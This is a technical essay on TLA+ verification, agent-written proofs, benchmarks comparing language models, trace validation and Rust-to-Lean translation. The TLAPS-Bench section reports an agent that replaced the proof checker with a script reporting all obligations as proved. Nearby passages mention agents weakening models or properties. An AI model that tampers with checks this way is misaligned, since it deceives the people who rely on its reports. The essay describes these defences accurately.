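Lamport's WF1 rule does this for weak fairness. It proves that *P* leads to *Q*, written *P* ⇝ *Q*, meaning that whenever *P* holds, *Q* holds then or later. For an action *A*, the rule has three premises:

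1. *P* ∧ [Next]<sub>vars</sub> ⇒ *P*′ ∨ *Q*′. From a state where *P* holds, every permitted step ends in a state where *P* or *Q* holds.
2. *P* ∧ ⟨Next ∧ *A*⟩<sub>vars</sub> ⇒ *Q*′. From a state where *P* holds, an *A* step ends in a state where *Q* holds. The angle brackets mean that the step changes at least one variable.
3. *P* ⇒ ENABLED ⟨*A*⟩<sub>vars</sub>. Wherever *P* holds, an *A* step is possible.

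The conclusion is that □[Next]<sub>vars</sub> ∧ WF<sub>vars</sub>(*A*) ⇒ (*P* ⇝ *Q*). To see why, suppose *P* holds at some point and *Q* never holds from then on. By the first premise *P* then holds forever, so by the third *A* stays possible forever. Weak fairness requires *A* to happen eventually, and by the second premise *Q* holds when it does, which contradicts the assumption.

In the locked shop, let *P* be "*a* is about to take", *Q* be "*a* is done" and *A* be `Take(a)`. No other client's step changes what *a* will do next, `Take(a)` makes *a* done, and `Take(a)` is possible whenever *a* is about to take. So a client who has checked the stock eventually gets the item. Applying the rule again shows that, if there is at least one client and checking is also weakly fair, the initial state leads to a state in which some client is about to take. Chaining the two results proves that the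 item eventually sells.

The three premises concern only single states and single steps, so an SMT solver can check them much as it checks an invariant. Choosing the chain is the hard part. Strelbytska and colleagues' agents used a chain of about 15 links in one proof, and the reviewing agent insisted on one reusable lemma before the prover could repeat the same argument for each link.

WF1 also fails, as it should, to prove that every client who wants an item gets one, because another client may buy the item first, and then `Check` is no longer possible. Proving this for the shop that restocks every morning requires strong fairness and a different rule.

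### Translating TLA+ into Verus

Strelbytska and colleagues wanted proofs of this kind for existing specifications. They collected 16,459 pairs of a specification and one property from 838 GitHub repositories and translated them into Verus. In the translation, an execution becomes a function from positions 0, 1, 2 and so on to states. "Always *P*" becomes "*P* holds at every position", and "eventually *P*" becomes "*P* holds at some position". A supporting library, based on earlier work on controllers for the cluster manager Kubernetes, supplies proved rules such as WF1.

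They translated everything in two ways. The first used TranSpec, a conventional program that applies fixed rules. TLA+ has no types and Verus requires them, so for the shop, TranSpec would have to infer that `stock` is an integer and that `pc` gives each client one of three values. It also has to decide whether `f[x]` refers to a function, a sequence or a map, and to find triggers for the solver. The second used a language-model agent to translate and another language model to judge whether the translation was faithful. Agents can handle unusual syntax and recover assumptions that the specification's author left in TLC's configuration file.

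| | TranSpec | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs attempted | 16,459 | 16,459 |
| Not translated | 10,389 | |
| Judged unprovable | | 2,851 |
| Trivial or vacuous | 145 | 1,235 |
| Rejected by Verus | 765 | |
| Property of unknown type | | 21 |
| Well-formed problems | 5,160 | 12,352 |
| Proved | 3,094 | 492 of a sample of 500 |

Anthropic's Opus wrote the proofs, which had to pass the merge gate described earlier. Strelbytska and colleagues drew the 500 problems from those whose TranSpec version they had already proved, so the 492 successes do not imply a general success rate of 98%. They show that agents' translations rarely made a provable problem unprovable in practice. Four of the eight failures came from errors at the language model's provider, and all four succeeded when rerun.

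The 60% for TranSpec's output is a fairer indication, but it covers only the third of the pairs that TranSpec could turn into well-formed problems. Nobody knows how many of the 2,066 unproved ones are false, because the pipeline can't reliably distinguish a false property from a true one that is too hard to prove. Strelbytska and colleagues call this the pipeline's main limitation.

Proofs for the agents' translations cost slightly more than proofs for TranSpec's, about $2.07 each against $1.67, mostly because the agents' triggers caused errors that the prover had to fix. Most of the extra cost came from the translations themselves, on which the agents used about $16,200 worth of tokens. TranSpec needs no language model to translate.

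### What the pipeline revealed about specifications

The agents judged 2,851 pairs, about one in six, to be unprovable. These are a language model's judgments, not disproofs, and many of the properties are probably true under assumptions that the author never wrote into the specification. For example, suppose the shop's starting stock were a constant that only the TLC configuration set to 1. The specification alone would then permit a starting stock of −3, so `NoOversell` could not be proved from it.

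Another 1,235 problems were trivial or vacuous. Strelbytska and colleagues identified them by checking whether Verus accepted an empty proof. That test misses subtler cases, such as the public election protocol in which no computer in a group can ever stand for election. The specification's author had also written a liveness property, that some computer eventually becomes leader. Once the specification's parse errors are repaired, every behaviour with three or more computers violates that property. The safety property therefore held only because the protocol was broken, and checking the liveness property would have revealed this.

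Translation can introduce errors. While selecting problems for a comparison of language models, Strelbytska and colleagues found that the two versions of one deliberately faulty specification contained opposite theorems. Neither kind of translation is guaranteed to preserve the meaning of the original.

### Eleven language models on four kinds of property

The comparison used 40 problems, ten for each kind of property. Each language model made three separate tries per problem, with up to ten rounds of feedback from Verus, and one success was enough. These are the numbers solved in TranSpec's versions, with the total for the agents' versions in the last column:

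| Language model | Type invariants | Other invariants | Other safety | Liveness | Total of 40 | Agents' versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 40 |
| GPT-5.6-sol-pro | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 40 |
| Grok 4.5 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 38 | 39 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 35 | 39 |
| GLM-5.2 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 6 | 33 | 36 |
| Qwen3.8-flash | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 32 | 33 |
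| GPT-5.6-terra | 8 | 10 | 8 | 4 | 30 | 30 |
| Grok 4.3 | 8 | 4 | 7 | 2 | 21 | 27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 5 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

"Other safety" mostly covers rules about which steps are allowed, such as a counter that may only go up.

Liveness problems are the hardest kind, with 58 successes out of a possible 110, compared with 73 to 76 for each of the other kinds. They are about as long as the safety problems, so length doesn't explain the difference. Proofs about whole executions use more statements of the form "for every position" and "there is a position". Errors with the triggers for such statements caused 24% of failures on liveness problems, compared with 6% to 11% on the other kinds.

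Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol-pro both got perfect scores. A problem qualified only if the pipeline had already proved it, and Opus had written those proofs, so Opus 5 was always likely to do well, while GPT-5.6-sol-pro had no such advantage. Price did not predict results well. Grok 4.5 cost $57 for the whole TranSpec set and beat Sonnet 5, which cost $293.

### Proofs in TLA+ itself

Strelbytska and colleagues chose Verus partly because they considered TLAPS inadequate for arbitrary temporal properties. Cheng and colleagues call this a misunderstanding. TLAPS splits a temporal proof into parts and passes the purely temporal reasoning to a dedicated prover, LS4. Their results at least partly support them, since agents using TLAPS proved every target, including liveness, for FLASH, a protocol that keeps processors' caches consistent. Verus still has the advantage of letting a specification and a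 Rust program share one language, but TLA-Verus leaves proving that the program refines the specification to future work.

TLAPS-Bench contains 95 specifications and 265 targets. An agent gets the specification and the property, without hints. Cheng and colleagues contrast this with the benchmark in *Towards Language Model Guided TLA+ Proof Automation* (2025), which supplies the inductive invariants. The agent may use TLC and Apalache to test ideas, but only a complete TLAPS proof or a valid counterexample counts. Grading takes place in a clean container to guard against tampering, since one agent had replaced the TLAPS program with a script that reported all 214 obligations as proved.

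Cheng and colleagues retire targets once they become too easy, which left 70 for the November 2026 evaluation. They tested only OpenAI's models, with three tries each:

| Language model, at maximum reasoning effort | Targets proved, of 70 | Cost of all runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 31 | $329 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 | $1,086 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 15 | $5,602 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 7 | $31 |

At lower effort, Sol and Astra still proved 24 or 25 targets, while the other two proved none. Sol's 44% covers only the hard targets left in the collection, so it understates what agents can do with TLA+ specifications in general.

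The remaining specifications are often close to real code. For etcd's version of Raft, Sol proved that each term has at most one leader, but not that committed entries survive. According to Antithesis, those targets were still unproved on 20 November. By then, Antithesis had proved Raft's core safety properties for its own models of the etcd and HashiCorp libraries. It had refined its models until it could prove these properties, whereas the benchmark's models were built for comparison with recorded runs.

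Most failed attempts (1,455) ended with an incomplete proof, typically because the agent never found a strong enough invariant. In another 537, the agent gave an automatic prover the whole target at once. Astra did something similar with a database protocol by Cahill, where it had to prove that concurrent transactions have the same effect as running them one at a time. It had a good plan to assign each transaction a rank that rises along every dependency, so that dependencies can't form a cycle. It proved the supporting lemmas and then repeatedly sent the solver the entire claim that every step preserves the invariant, but the solver never proved it.

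Persistence alone wasn't enough to prove ZooKeeper's leadership properties. GPT-5.6-terra wrote about 13,000 lines of intermediate proofs and ran out of tokens. Astra proved both properties by treating a recorded vote and an acknowledgement still in transit as claims of support for a leader. One invariant about such claims let it handle many different actions in the same way.

### What model checking is still for

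In August 2026 Andrew Helwer, who has written a guide to building a TLA+ model checker, asked what becomes of model checkers like TLC when proofs are cheap. In Helwer's account, engineers used to choose between proving a system correct, which took great effort, and model checking it, which gave perhaps 80% of the confidence for 20% of the work. Proofs about systems tend to need many tedious steps but little deep mathematics, which suits language models. An engineer can now pay for a decent chance of getting a correctness proof, and it hardly matters that nobody can understand the proof if the proof checker is sound.

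Helwer considers checking states one by one technically obsolete since the mid-1990s, when symbolic methods arrived. These methods reason about formulas and handle far larger systems. The older approach survived because any software engineer can understand breadth-first search, estimate how many states a model has and adjust the model. Symbolic tools are harder to understand, and a small change to a formula can turn a check that takes under a second into one that never finishes. But Helwer doubts that being understandable is enough to keep finite-state checkers relevant.

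That leaves two uses, both in testing real programs. A model can generate test cases that push the program through unusual states, or it can serve as the reference for trace validation. Both are painful to add to existing software, because almost none of it was designed to be tested this way. Helwer therefore expects the field to split between formal proofs and deterministic simulation testing. The latter runs the real program in an environment that controls timing and other sources of randomness, so a failing run can be repeated exactly. TLA+ would keep its value for people who use it to think clearly about a design.

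*Towards Autonomous Protocol Proofs* praises Claude's proofs but still considers model checking over a large enough state space a better use of effort, partly because it is easy to repeat after a change. The two proof projects also suggest a use for model checking that Helwer doesn't list, which is discarding bad invariants before trying to prove them. Cheng and colleagues' agents do this constantly. A failed proof attempt leaves open whether the property is false or just hard to prove, a problem that Strelbytska and colleagues could not solve, whereas a five-step counterexample shows that it is false. If a design is still changing and probably still wrong, a quick search for counterexamples is worth running before attempting a proof.

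## Checking running systems against a TLA+ model

A TLA+ model can pass TLC and have a complete proof while the program it describes is wrong. Wayne counts this among the familiar weaknesses of TLA+, since correct designs don't automatically turn into correct code. Suppose the shop's programmers have read the repaired model and put a lock around each sale:

```python
def buy(client):
    with stock_lock:
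        if db.get("stock") > 0:
            left = db.decrement("stock")
            trace.write(client=client, stock=left)
```

`stock_lock` only works within one running copy of the program, and the shop runs two copies to handle its traffic. Client *a* on one copy and client *b* on the other can both see one item left and both take it. The shop can therefore oversell even though the model is right and the code looks like the single step `Reserve`.

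The last line of the function logs every sale. Trace validation can then expose the problem by using a tool to check whether the model allows what the log contains.

### Matching a log to the model

*Validating System Executions with the TLA+ Tools* (Chamayou, Loillier and colleagues, 2024) divides checking a running system into four steps. Each machine logs its relevant events, and a script merges the logs. The tool then constructs the behaviours that fit the merged log and looks for one that the specification allows.

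Each log entry has to record the state at the moment the step takes effect. In the listing, `left` is the value returned by the decrement. If the code read the stock again after releasing the lock, even a correct program could produce an impossible log. For example, with two items in stock, client *a* could take one and *b* the other before *a*'s copy of the program reads the stock. Both log entries would then give a stock of 0, which no sequence of two correct sales produces.

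Merging can cause a similar problem. If the clock on *b*'s machine is slightly behind, sorting by timestamp can put "*b* reserved, stock 0" before "*a* reserved, stock 1", as if a sale had increased the stock. It is safer to fix only the orders that are guaranteed, such as a message being sent before it is received, and let the search try different orders for the other events.

Next, somebody has to relate the log to the model's variables. The model's `stock` is the number in the database. No variable in the program corresponds to `pc`, but a logged sale means the client's entry in `pc` changed from `"check"` to `"done"`.

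Here is the search for the log "*a* reserved, stock 0; *b* reserved, stock −1", using the repaired model with `Clients = {"a", "b"}`:

```
---- MODULE ShopTrace ----
EXTENDS Shop, Sequences
VARIABLE i

Trace == << [client |-> "a", stock |-> 0],
            [client |-> "b", stock |-> -1] >>

TraceInit == Init /\ i = 1
TraceNext == /\ i <= Len(Trace)
             /\ Reserve(Trace[i].client)
             /\ stock' = Trace[i].stock
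             /\ i' = i + 1
====
```

The variable `i` is the position in the log. Each step must be a `Reserve` step that the model permits and must match the next log entry. The first entry fits, because *a*'s purchase takes the stock from 1 to 0. The second doesn't, because `Reserve("b")` requires a stock above zero. TLC cannot get past the second entry, so the log fails the check.

One way to test whether a log fits the model is to have TLC check the invariant `i <= Len(Trace)`, which holds only if no behaviour of the model matches the whole log. A violation therefore means that the log fits, and the counterexample is a behaviour that matches it.

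A script that looked for negative numbers in the log would also have caught this sale, but it would miss the write-back bug from the opening example, where both clients read a stock of 1 and both write back 0. The log of that bug, "*a* reserved, stock 0; *b* reserved, stock 0", satisfies `NoOversell` but matches no behaviour of the model, because the second sale starts with a stock of 0. Comparing the log with the model step by step can therefore catch errors for which nobody wrote an invariant.

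*Specula* points out that a rejected log shows exactly where the model and the code diverge. Somebody still has to find out whether the code is wrong, the model is wrong, or the log recorded a correct run inaccurately.

### When the log leaves things out

Recording every variable at every step adds a lot of overhead, so real logs are usually incomplete. Suppose the shop has one item and sells it twice, but its log contains only the buyers' names. If the model allows the shop to open with either one or two items, TLC tries both. The second sale is impossible with a starting stock of one, but both sales are possible with a starting stock of two, so the log passes despite the double sale.

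It passes because a single fit is enough. If *T* is the set of behaviours that fit the log and *S* is the set that the specification allows, Chamayou and colleagues' test is

*T* ∩ *S* ≠ ∅.

Each omission from the log makes *T* larger, so the test gets easier to pass, but some omissions matter much more than others. Adding one entry with the opening stock would be enough to catch the double sale, because the model determines the stock after each sale.

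Gaps in the log also make the search longer. If the model had separate `Check` and `Take` steps but the log recorded only the takes, TLC would have to try every point where the unrecorded checks could have happened.

### Generating tests from the model

Engineers can also generate tests for a program from its TLA+ model. TLC can output the whole graph of the model's states and steps, and a generator turns each path through the graph into a test. The test makes the program take the same steps and compares the results with the model's.

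The repaired shop has only two complete paths, one in which *a* buys the item and one in which *b* does. The faulty program with two locks passes both tests because it can do everything the model allows, but it can also do something the model does not allow.

MongoDB (2025) explains the difference between trace validation and test generation by comparing two sets of behaviours, the implementation's and the specification's. Trace validation looks for an implementation behaviour that the specification forbids, while test generation looks for a specification behaviour that the implementation can't follow. Refinement rules out only the first kind of mismatch. For example, a program that always served *a* first would never oversell, but it would fail the test in which *b* buys.

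Generated tests are more powerful when the program's inputs fully determine its result, because running a test once and comparing the result with the expected one is then enough to check that case.

A concurrent program can run its operations in many orders, and the test has to control which one occurs. To reproduce "*a* checks, *b* checks, *a* takes", the test has to pause *a* between its two operations. *Sedeve-Kit, a Specification-Driven Development Framework for Building Distributed Systems* (2025) does this with a controller that makes the program run its actions in the test's order. The developer has to build a library into the program so that it can exchange messages with the controller. SandTable, one of the newer tools that MongoDB's retrospective covers, instead intercepts the program's calls to the operating system, so it doesn't depend on the programming language.

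Most models also have far too many paths to test them all, so the tests must either use a very small configuration or cover only a sample of the paths.

### MongoDB's two attempts

In 2020, engineers at MongoDB applied both methods to real products. Judah Schvimer and a colleague tried trace validation on the MongoDB server, and Max Hirschhorn generated tests for a library that synchronised data on mobile devices.

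The server project used an existing TLA+ specification, `RaftMongo`. A MongoDB database usually runs on three servers. One server, the leader, receives all writes, and the others copy its log. The specification covers how the servers learn which writes a majority has copied. Its two properties were that the servers never lose such a write and that every server eventually learns of the newest one.

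The two engineers added logging code to the server and selected about 300 handwritten tests and a randomised test that repeatedly cut and restored network connections. They ran all three servers on one machine, which avoided unsynchronised clocks. A Python script merged the logs and converted them into a sequence of TLA+ states for TLC to check.

The logs never matched the specification. After ten weeks, the engineers stopped.

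One cause was the difficulty of recording the values of several variables at a single moment. The server runs many threads and deliberately has no global lock that would freeze them all. They took a month to find a way to take a consistent snapshot, and by then they worried that they had changed the server too much for the tests to be realistic.

The other cause was a known simplification in the specification. When leadership changes, the old leader steps down before the new one steps up. `RaftMongo` modeled the two events as one step because it was not mainly about elections. The engineers tried to hide the difference in the Python script but never succeeded. They eventually decided they should have made the specification more realistic, but they had run out of time. Most of their work was also specific to `RaftMongo`, so checking another specification would have meant nearly starting again.

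Hirschhorn's project went much better. The mobile library let people edit data offline and merged their changes later. Clients and server had shared C++ code for merging, but MongoDB had just rewritten the server in Go, and the C++ and Go versions had to resolve every conflict identically. Hirschhorn concentrated on the most complicated part, 21 rules for merging changes to arrays, which filled about 1,000 lines of C++. Translating them into TLA+ by hand took two weeks.

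TLC found a bug before there were any tests. The model checker crashed when one participant swapped two array elements while another moved an element, because the merging algorithm recursed forever. The C++ code had the same infinite recursion, and the team withdrew the swap operation.

Hirschhorn then limited the model to three participants who each make one change to an array of three elements. The limited model had 30,184 states and 4,913 complete behaviours, and a program generated a C++ test for each behaviour. In a simplified example with two participants, the array starts as {1, 2, 3}. One participant changes the third element to 4 while the other deletes the second, and both must end up with {1, 4}.

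| Tests of the merging code | Branches of the code they ran |
|---|---|
| Handwritten tests | 21% |
| Millions of runs of AFL, a tool that generates random inputs | 92% |
| The 4,913 generated tests | 100% |

MongoDB's retrospective concludes that either method can work or fail depending on the circumstances, and Hirschhorn's project had the easier circumstances. Hirschhorn copied the model from the code, so they had the same structure from the start. Each test controlled its inputs and could check the result after all participants had synchronised, with no need to freeze a busy server. `RaftMongo`, by contrast, was a highly abstract specification that engineers had written long after most of the server.

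If MongoDB tried trace validation again, it would fix each mismatch as soon as one appeared and record events that are easy to observe, such as network messages, instead of internal variables. The company cites the Confidential Consortium Framework, another large C++ system with a consensus protocol, as a success. Its developers spent months bringing their specifications and code into line, found several bugs, and now check conformance continuously. They used newer features of TLC that infer values missing from a log. In 2020, MongoDB's engineers had considered logging fewer variables, but feared that the check would become too permissive, as it did with the shop's list of names.

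Coding agents have reduced the work this checking takes. Specula's agents decide where to put the recording calls, the job that used up most of MongoDB's budget. Specula's developers have applied it to 48 open-source systems, including MongoDB. Agents can also rewrite a model much faster than an engineer can, but they still have to notice when a rewrite is needed, which is often. *Multi-Grained Specifications for Distributed System Model Checking and Verification* found that gaps between model and code are widespread, often because developers optimise the code and leave the optimisation out of the model. For example, one indivisible step of ZooKeeper's protocol is several concurrent operations in the code.

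### Checking in production

Tests might never reveal the shop's faulty lock. A developer testing on a laptop probably runs one copy of the program, and the lock works with one copy. The bug appears only in production, which is a good reason to keep comparing the program with its model after release.

*How we continuously validate formal specifications in production* (Couvrat, 2026) reports that Datadog, a company that sells monitoring software, uses a tool called FETCh to continuously check production behaviour against TLA+ specifications. FETCh has uncovered a subtle bug that conventional testing had not exposed. This kind of check can only find a violation after it has happened, so in the shop example, the second customer would already have paid.

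Ordinary trace validation stops at the first log entry that doesn't fit the model, which is a problem for a tool that runs continuously but not for a test. The shop's model doesn't allow stock to fall to −1, so everything in the log after the bad sale would go unchecked.

*Monitoring and Verification of Multitenant Kubernetes Clusters using TLA+ Trace Checking* (Silaş and Crăciun, 2026) describes how to check audit logs from Kubernetes, a system that runs applications on a cluster of computers, against a TLA+ model. Several teams, called tenants, often share one cluster, and none should have access to another's resources. Kubernetes can already log requests, so nobody has to add recording code. For each attempted access, the TLA+ model determines whether the current permissions allow it and whether it respects the boundaries between tenants. If the permissions allow an access that crosses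 a boundary, they are misconfigured.

The checking version of the model accepts every event in the log, even forbidden ones, because they have already happened. When an event is forbidden, the model updates its state, records an alert and continues. It compares the violations before and after each event so that an old violation doesn't trigger a new alert every time. TLC needs a finite input, so the tool feeds it the log in batches and saves the final state of each batch as the starting state of the next.

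This check is weaker than trace validation, and Silaş and Crăciun call it policy monitoring rather than conformance checking. It detects violations of the listed policies but cannot detect when Kubernetes takes a step that the original model wouldn't allow. They tried it on a small cluster of virtual machines, so it hasn't been tested with a large company's traffic.

*Closing the verification loop*, by Keles, Menon and colleagues, describes how Datadog used TLA+ in a similar way for Helix, a message-streaming service written by coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. The team had agents generate TLA+ specifications from its design documents. It then reused the specifications' invariants in a model checker, in simulated runs of the real code and in monitoring of a staging environment. One invariant is that consumers must be able to read every message the service has acknowledged.

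The simulations found most of the interesting problems. In one case, Helix removed data from memory before it had safely reached the disk, so the data was lost when the simulator made the disk fail at that moment. Keles and colleagues argue that repeated automatic checks of this kind can replace code review as the main source of confidence, because agents produce changes faster than people can read them.

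Reusing only the invariants leaves out the rest of the model, and Keles and colleagues acknowledge that incomplete invariants can create "automated confidence in incorrect behavior". They recommend using production data to find where the model and reality differ. This is sensible advice, but it also favors their company, which sells the monitoring.

### Two Raft libraries

The most thorough recent attempt to connect models with existing code is a November 2026 study by Antithesis, which Rohan Padhye and Wayne wrote up. Antithesis sells deterministic simulation testing as a service, and the study is partly an advertisement for it. The company has published the resulting models and proofs, so anyone can inspect them.

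The study covers two libraries that implement Raft, one from etcd and one from HashiCorp. Raft has a formal specification and a proof, but earlier in 2026 Lim reported in *finding bugs in raft implementations* that Antithesis had found bugs in every Raft implementation it had tested, including HashiCorp's. These bugs broke Raft's main guarantee, that servers never apply different commands at the same position in their logs. Padhye and Wayne attribute such bugs to differences between the published protocol and the software. Developers change the algorithm to make it faster, add unverified features and break assumptions the original proof depends on.

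So they set out to prove the designs the two libraries actually use. Claude Fable 5.2 inferred a TLA+ model from each library's code. People told it which features to include and which scenarios to check, and reviewed the safety properties by hand, which guards against an agent weakening them.

The team then alternated between testing, model checking and proof. Antithesis ran the real libraries under simulated faults, and trace validation compared the runs with the models. TLC searched the models for violations of the properties. Agents also tried to prove the properties, and a failed proof could point to a gap in the model or a bug in the code. The team patched the bugs and corrected the models until the proofs were complete and every test run conformed to the models.

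The proofs and the test runs complement each other, much as SysMoBench's invariant and conformance phases do. If an agent ruled out a race by adding a condition to the model, as Claude 3.7 did in Wayne's trial, the model would reject any log in which the race occurred. If the agent loosened the model to fit every log, the proof would probably fail. A false condition can still go undetected if no test run triggers the race, so the result depends on how well the simulation finds rare timings, which is the service Antithesis sells.

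The final proofs cover Raft's core safety properties, among them:

- Election Safety: each term has at most one leader.
- Leader Completeness: once the servers have committed an entry, every later leader has it.
- State-Machine Safety: no two servers apply different entries at the same position.

Because these are safety properties, a cluster that never managed to elect a leader would satisfy all three.

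Both models include snapshots, which replace old log entries with a summary, and the deliberate transfer of leadership. They also include pre-votes, which let a server check whether it could win an election before it starts one. Only the etcd model includes adding and removing servers, where etcd intentionally departs from the published protocol. The HashiCorp model also omits background writes to storage and a way of ensuring that reads return current data.

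Antithesis says its guarantees apply to the designs, and only for the modelled features with the team's fixes and workarounds in place. Someone who runs an unpatched copy of either library can't rely on them. The etcd project already had a TLA+ model meant for trace validation, but it had fallen out of date, and the new models will need upkeep too.

### What conforming runs leave open

Trace validation is practical because it takes the program's states from a real execution, without interpreting the source code. Relying on real executions is also its main limitation. Kuppe notes in *Trace Validation* that the method covers only some of a system's possible executions.

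If a million independent sales all conform to the model, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about three in a million. A shop with a million sales a day could still oversell three times a day. Real runs also tend to resemble one another, so a million of them usually provide less evidence than a million independent ones. And the estimate holds only while conditions stay the same. If the shop ran a single copy during those million sales, they provide no evidence about what happens with two.

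A log, like any finite record, also can't refute a liveness property.

A model is useful even though a script could check the recorded states for violations directly, because TLC has explored orders of events that no log contains. The more logs the model fits, the more plausible it is that TLC's search also covered the program's possible behaviors. This is the same kind of evidence that tests provide, and a single contrary log can overturn it. Silaş and Crăciun stress that checking traces proves neither the implementation nor the specification correct.

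A refinement proof covers every run. Let *f* be the function that turns a state *p* of the program into the corresponding state of the model. The proof has to establish two things:

Init<sub>program</sub>(*p*) ⇒ Init(*f*(*p*)), and

Inv(*p*) ∧ Step(*p*, *p*′) ⇒ [Next]<sub>vars</sub>(*f*(*p*), *f*(*p*′)).

The first condition covers the starting states. The second is the matching-step condition of the seL4 proof, with stuttering allowed. Inv is an invariant of the program. Trace validation checks the same correspondence for the pairs of states in a log and uses search to fill in whatever the log omits. Proving the two conditions establishes the correspondence for every pair of states the program could pass through, including very rare ones.

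Proofs that a program refines its TLA+ specification are rare because one step of the program usually doesn't match one step of the specification. *Validating Traces of Distributed Programs Against TLA+ Specifications* (Merz, 2025) describes such proofs as tedious, if they are possible at all.

A proof also depends on how its author describes the program. If the description includes both copies of the shop, the proof fails at the second sale, and the author finds the bug without running anything. If the author assumes there is only one copy, the proof is valid, but the shop still oversells once a second copy starts. A log from the working shop doesn't depend on that assumption, because it comes from however many copies are running.

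## Proofs about existing code, down to machine instructions

A refinement proof usually relies on a handwritten description of the program, and any mistake in the description carries over into the result. A proof about the code itself avoids that step, but the code exists in several forms: the source code people write, the machine instructions a compiler produces, and sometimes a translation for the proof assistant. A bug can appear in some of these forms but not others.

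Suppose the shop keeps its goods in 100 numbered slots, and each message from a customer names a slot to empty:

```c
uint32_t shelf[100];

void clear_slot(uint32_t slot) {
    if (slot + 1 <= 100)
        shelf[slot] = 0;
}
```

The slots run from 0 to 99, but the condition lets through 4,294,967,295, the largest 32-bit number, because adding one to it gives 0, which is less than 100. The function then writes to an address about 17 gigabytes past the shelf, which will most likely crash the program.

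A proof can attach to this function in three places:

| What the proof is about | What else must be correct, besides the specification and the hardware | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Source code, in a contract verifier | The verifier, its solver, the compiler and the build process | Hints for the solver |
| Source code translated into a proof assistant | The translator, the kernel, the compiler and the build process | Longer proofs, and the translator handles only part of the language |
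| Compiled instructions | The kernel, and the models of the processor and operating system | Very long proofs that hold for one binary |

### Proofs about source code

Verus would reject a Rust version of `clear_slot` because Verus requires a proof that ordinary machine arithmetic never overflows. The condition is correct in Dafny because Dafny's integers have no upper limit.

Either way, the proof covers only the source code, so somebody still has to trust the compiler and the rest of the build. In 2024 an attacker put a backdoor into liblzma, a compression library found on most Linux systems. A proof about the library's C files would not have revealed the backdoor, because the build scripts inserted it as prepared machine code.

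Agents have since proved parts of liblzma's decoder memory-safe at the source level. Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST*, worked in Rocq with VST, a toolkit for proofs about C. Such proofs are laborious because two C pointers may refer to the same memory, so each function's specification has to state which memory the function may touch. The agents took 1,595 sessions on `lzma_decode`, while people kept control of the models and specifications. The proofs hold if callers meet the stated preconditions and other functions satisfy the contracts that the team imported for them. The work also uncovered a case of undefined behavior involving empty input.

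### Translating Rust into Lean

Rust's rules remove much of this trouble with pointers. A function can borrow a value to change it, and nothing else may read or write that value until the borrow ends. A function that borrows the shelf and changes it therefore behaves like a Lean function that takes the old shelf and returns a new one.

The translator Aeneas uses this to turn Rust into Lean. As Li and Wang (2026) explain in *AUTOSPEC*, the Rust compiler first reduces the source to a simpler internal language. A tool called Charon rewrites the result so that every loan is explicit, and Aeneas then works through it symbolically and produces Lean definitions. With the notation slightly simplified, the Rust version of `clear_slot` becomes:

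```lean
def clear_slot (shelf : Array U32 100) (slot : U32) :
    Result (Array U32 100) := do
  let next ← slot + 1
  if next ≤ 100 then shelf.update slot 0
  else ok shelf
```

`Result` means the function returns either a shelf or a failure, and the arrow passes on any failure from the addition. If `slot` is 4,294,967,295, the addition fails. An agent that tries to prove that `clear_slot` never fails cannot prove it for this value. If a programmer changes the condition to `slot < 100`, the proof succeeds.

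Some functions return a reference to one slot in the shelf instead of changing the shelf directly. For these, Aeneas also generates a function that puts the caller's new value back into the shelf when the loan ends.

This route removes the solver from the trusted base, because Lean's kernel checks every step, but it adds Charon and Aeneas, and the compiler must still be trusted. Microsoft uses Aeneas on SymCrypt, its main cryptographic library, which it is rewriting in Rust. According to Lean's developers, the SymCrypt team verifies the code as its engineers wrote it, without a special subset of the language, and adapts the proofs when engineers optimise the code for particular processors. The tools don't support all of Rust, however, and Li and Wang had to rewrite some programs to remove unsupported features.

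The biggest gap is unsafe Rust, where programmers switch off some of the compiler's checks to control memory directly, because the translation relies on those checks. Google's Anneal project lets developers write Lean specifications in the comments of such code and state axioms for what an operation does when Lean can't analyze it. Proofs that use those axioms depend on them being correct. The guarantee is therefore weakest for unsafe code, which accounts for about two thirds of the vulnerabilities in Rust software, according to Lean's figures.

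### AutoSpec

Li and Wang used Aeneas to test how well agents prove properties of existing programs. AutoSpec has 159 Rust programs in nine areas, from sorting to cryptography, each with a human-written Lean specification. The specifications are long, averaging 87 lines for programs that average 171.

Each agent could make up to 100 tool calls per program (400 for Leanstral), and `comparator` had to accept the proof.

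| Language model | All 159 | 93 smaller programs | 66 larger programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 73.0% | 89.2% | 50.0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 18.9% | 25.8% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% | 17.2% | 6.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 10.7% | 16.1% | 3.0% |
| GLM 5.3 | 10.1% | 16.1% | 1.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 6.3% | 10.8% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.8% | 6.5% | 0% |
| Leanstral 1.5 | 2.5% | 4.3% | 0% |

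Opus 4.5 and Opus 5.5 both ran in Claude Code with the same limit on tool calls, so the rise from 3.8% to 73.0% must come mostly from the language model, not the tools around it. Opus 5.5 was the only one to solve any of the 20 matrix problems.

Most of the theorems in Opus 5.5's proofs are short, around eight to ten tactics each. But the largest tenth of the theorems contain almost half of all the tactics and, judging by their names, are mainly about loops, recursion and invariants. Agents also struggled to navigate Aeneas and its libraries, and general guidance that contained no hints about individual problems raised their success considerably.

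These proofs do not fully model computer arithmetic. Aeneas has no model of floating-point numbers, so Li and Wang replaced them with exact fractions or real numbers, which never need rounding. They also replaced most machine integers with mathematical ones, except for array positions and where a program depends on wraparound. If they did this to `slot`, `slot + 1 ≤ 100` would imply `slot ≤ 99`, and an agent could prove the buggy condition correct. Li and Wang acknowledge that their proofs are about idealised computations. The 73% therefore measures reasoning about algorithms, and a program that passed could still overflow.

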